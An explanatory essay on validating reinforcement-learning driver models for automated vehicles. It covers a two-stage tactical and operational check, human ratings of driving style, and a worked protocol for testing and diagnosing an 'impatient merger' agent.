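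A bad driver model can look good if it is judged only by the distance between its path and a person's. If the person changes lane safely and the model predicts a crash with a car in the next lane, the two paths may be only a metre or so apart. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022), in *A Human Factors Approach to Validating Driver Models for Interaction-aware Automated Vehicles*, therefore propose validating models in two stages. The researcher first checks whether the model chooses a manoeuvre that people make (tactical behaviour), and examines how it carries out the manoeuvre (operational behaviour) only if it does.

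They tried this on a driver model from a published controller for self-driving cars. Its reward is a weighted sum of four features: speed, position in the lane, closeness to the road edge and closeness to other cars. They used inverse reinforcement learning to fit separate weights to each of 5,581 lane changes on German motorways. The fitting failed for 41 per cent of them. They put each of the remaining 3,279 agents back into the scene it had learned from, where the human driver had changed lane, and gave it perfect knowledge of how the surrounding cars would move.

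| What the agent did | Share of agents |
|---|---|
| Changed lane | 40.2% |
| Collided | 26.7% |
| Stayed in its lane | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 15.0% |

The agents that changed lanes left smaller safety margins than human drivers. At the moment of the change, their headway averaged 0.85 seconds, compared with 1.05 for the humans. Their inverse time to collision averaged 0.47 per second instead of 0.19, which corresponds to roughly two seconds from impact instead of five. The agents that stayed in their lane tailgated the car ahead, whereas people tend to drift back and forth around a preferred gap.

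Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the closeness feature, which penalises an area of fixed size around each car. When a person changed lane into such an area, the fitting could reproduce this only by giving closeness a low weight. The agent then had no reason to enter the penalised area in the next lane, so it stayed in its own lane, where the penalty was too small to keep it from hitting the car ahead. They conclude that more recordings would not solve the problem, because the features themselves were wrong, not just the weights. They recommend features based on research into human driving, such as time to collision.

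The reward may not be the only cause of the failures. The agents planned only a fifth of a second ahead, so the benefit of overtaking a lorry came too late to affect their choices. Testing a longer horizon could have shown how many of the failures came from planning, but Siebinga and colleagues did not do this.

### Asking people to judge the style

Words such as "impatient" and "aggressive" describe how a driver appears to others, so people's judgement is relevant evidence. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) tracked how safe participants felt during merges with cars controlled by either another person or an automated system. Participants had no clear information about which kind of car they were meeting, but some described a difference in driving, calling it more assertive, more aggressive or harder to read. Five of 13 said they responded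 by taking the initiative, and seven said they became more conservative. The same driver can therefore prompt opposite responses from other people, which a judge who only watches a video would not experience.

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2018), every participant tried all the styles because each had to choose a favourite. The researchers checked that the aggressive style had a lower defensiveness score than the defensive one, so the labels reflected a difference between them. When screening participants, they asked about driving habits without using the word "style", to avoid revealing the study's purpose.

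*MAVERIC* (2023), which presents a method for personalising a self-driving car, used questionnaires about how similar and how aggressive the driving seemed. The paper cautions that no earlier work had verified these questionnaires. A high aggressiveness rating is hard to interpret without knowing how reliably the questions measure aggressiveness. One of the studies also recruited participants only from the researchers' own organisation.

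These studies concern self-driving cars that people would ride in or meet on the road, not agents that simulate human drivers, so they give little direct evidence of whether people can recognise a style that a designer wrote into a reward. They do suggest asking people about aggressiveness and readability separately, because a badly trained agent that hesitates and then pulls suddenly into a gap may seem aggressive to the driver it surprises, even if its reward didn't favour hurrying.

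### A protocol for an impatient merger

Suppose a tester wants an impatient driver, who gives up some following distance and comfort to join the motorway sooner but notices other cars as quickly as anyone and doesn't want to crash. Of the weight shared between speed, gap and smoothness, the ordinary driver gives a third to speed and the impatient driver gives 70 per cent. All the numbers in this protocol are illustrative.

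In a merging conflict, an agent that always starts slightly ahead could look impatient whatever its reward. *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic* (Siebinga, 2024) describes an experiment in which pairs of people resolved merging conflicts in a simplified simulator. Which car went first depended mostly on the cars' initial positions and speeds, not on differences between the drivers. Every driver in the comparison should therefore face the same 400 unseen conflicts from the same starting points, including many in which neither car has a clear advantage.

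The tester fixes the following predictions before training. Each compares the impatient driver with the ordinary one.

| Measure | In the reward? | Prediction | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to join the lane | Indirectly, through speed | Shorter | At least 1 second shorter |
| Headway left for the car behind | No | Shorter | At least 0.3 seconds shorter |
| Conflicts in which the other car goes first | No | Fewer | At least 15 percentage points fewer |
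| Delay before braking for a sudden obstacle | No | Unchanged | Within 0.1 seconds |
| Distance from the lane centre on an empty road | No | Unchanged | Within 10 centimetres |
| Collisions the driver causes | Yes | Still very rare | None in 3,000 merges |

The last three rows help to separate impatience from inattention, clumsiness and recklessness, and follow from SavviDriver's division between functional and non-functional goals. With no collisions in 3,000 independent merges, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true collision rate is below about 0.1 per cent. For the third row, if the ordinary driver gives way in 60 per cent of conflicts and the impatient one in 45 per cent, 400 conflicts for each driver are enough to detect the 15-point difference, because its standard error is about 3.5 points.

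The comparison between the impatient and ordinary drivers also needs a cautious driver and a second ordinary driver trained with a different random seed. The difference between the two ordinary drivers shows how much agents vary by chance, and the impatient driver must differ from the ordinary one by clearly more than that. The predicted differences should also appear in all five training runs, and merging time should fall steadily as the speed weight rises through five values between 1/3 and 0.8.

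To compare the agent with people, the tester can have volunteers drive the same conflicts twice, once normally and once as if they were late, in random order. This adapts Srewa and colleagues' design. People acting impatient in a simulator face no real danger and may exaggerate, so recordings of real merges would help too. The tester first compares the choice of manoeuvre (entering ahead, entering behind, stopping or colliding) and then, where the choices match, compares headways and merging times. The agent passes if its distributions are closer to those of the hurried drives than to those of the normal ones, for example if $D$ is 0.15 for the hurried drives and 0.40 for the normal ones.

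Judges then watch 40 pairs of unlabelled clips. Each pair shows the impatient and the ordinary driver from the same starting point, and the judges say which driver is more impatient. A judge who guessed would get 30 or more right only about once in 900 attempts. The tester mixes in pairs that show the two ordinary drivers, for which the answers should split roughly evenly. Judges also say, as a separate question, which driver seems more like a person.

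### When the impatient merger fails

The goal scores and style measures together suggest where a failure comes from. "High return" here means a return at least as high as that of a scripted drive in the intended style.

| Return | Style measures | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Pass | The reward and the training both worked |
| High | Fail | The reward favours a different driver |
| Low | Fail | Training failed, and the reward remains untested |
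| Low | Pass | The style may be an accident of unfinished training |

A tester can script the intended behaviour and compare its return with the agent's to see whether the training or the reward is at fault. Suppose the agent stops at the end of the slip road and joins only after 25 seconds. The reward is 10 for joining, −0.5 per second, −2 for merging into a short gap and −100 for a crash, with no discounting, so the agent's return is −2.5. A scripted merge that takes 6 seconds and uses a short gap has a return of 5, which is higher, so the fault is in the training. If the penalty for a short gap were 10 points instead, the scripted merge would have a return of −3, which is lower than the agent's, and the reward would be at fault.

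Knox and colleagues recommend this comparison of returns, but a risky manoeuvre must be repeated many times to estimate its average return. If the scripted merge with the smaller gap penalty crashed 5 per cent of the time, its average return would be −0.4, still better than waiting. If it crashed 10 per cent of the time, the average would be −5.8, which is worse than waiting. The tester would then have to look for a safer way to merge before concluding that the reward is at fault.

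If the reward favours merging but the agent waits, the tester can train it for longer, try other random seeds, or start it from the scripted drive. If it still waits, the cause may be what it observes or how far ahead it looks. An agent that can't see fast cars approaching from behind may earn the most reward by waiting, even if the reward was written for an impatient driver.

If the reward is wrong, the designer changes it and trains again. The style measures already used then lose some of their value, because adjusting the weights until the agent does well on them in effect adds them to the reward. The designer needs to test the final agent in new scenes and on at least one measure that nobody used while adjusting the reward.
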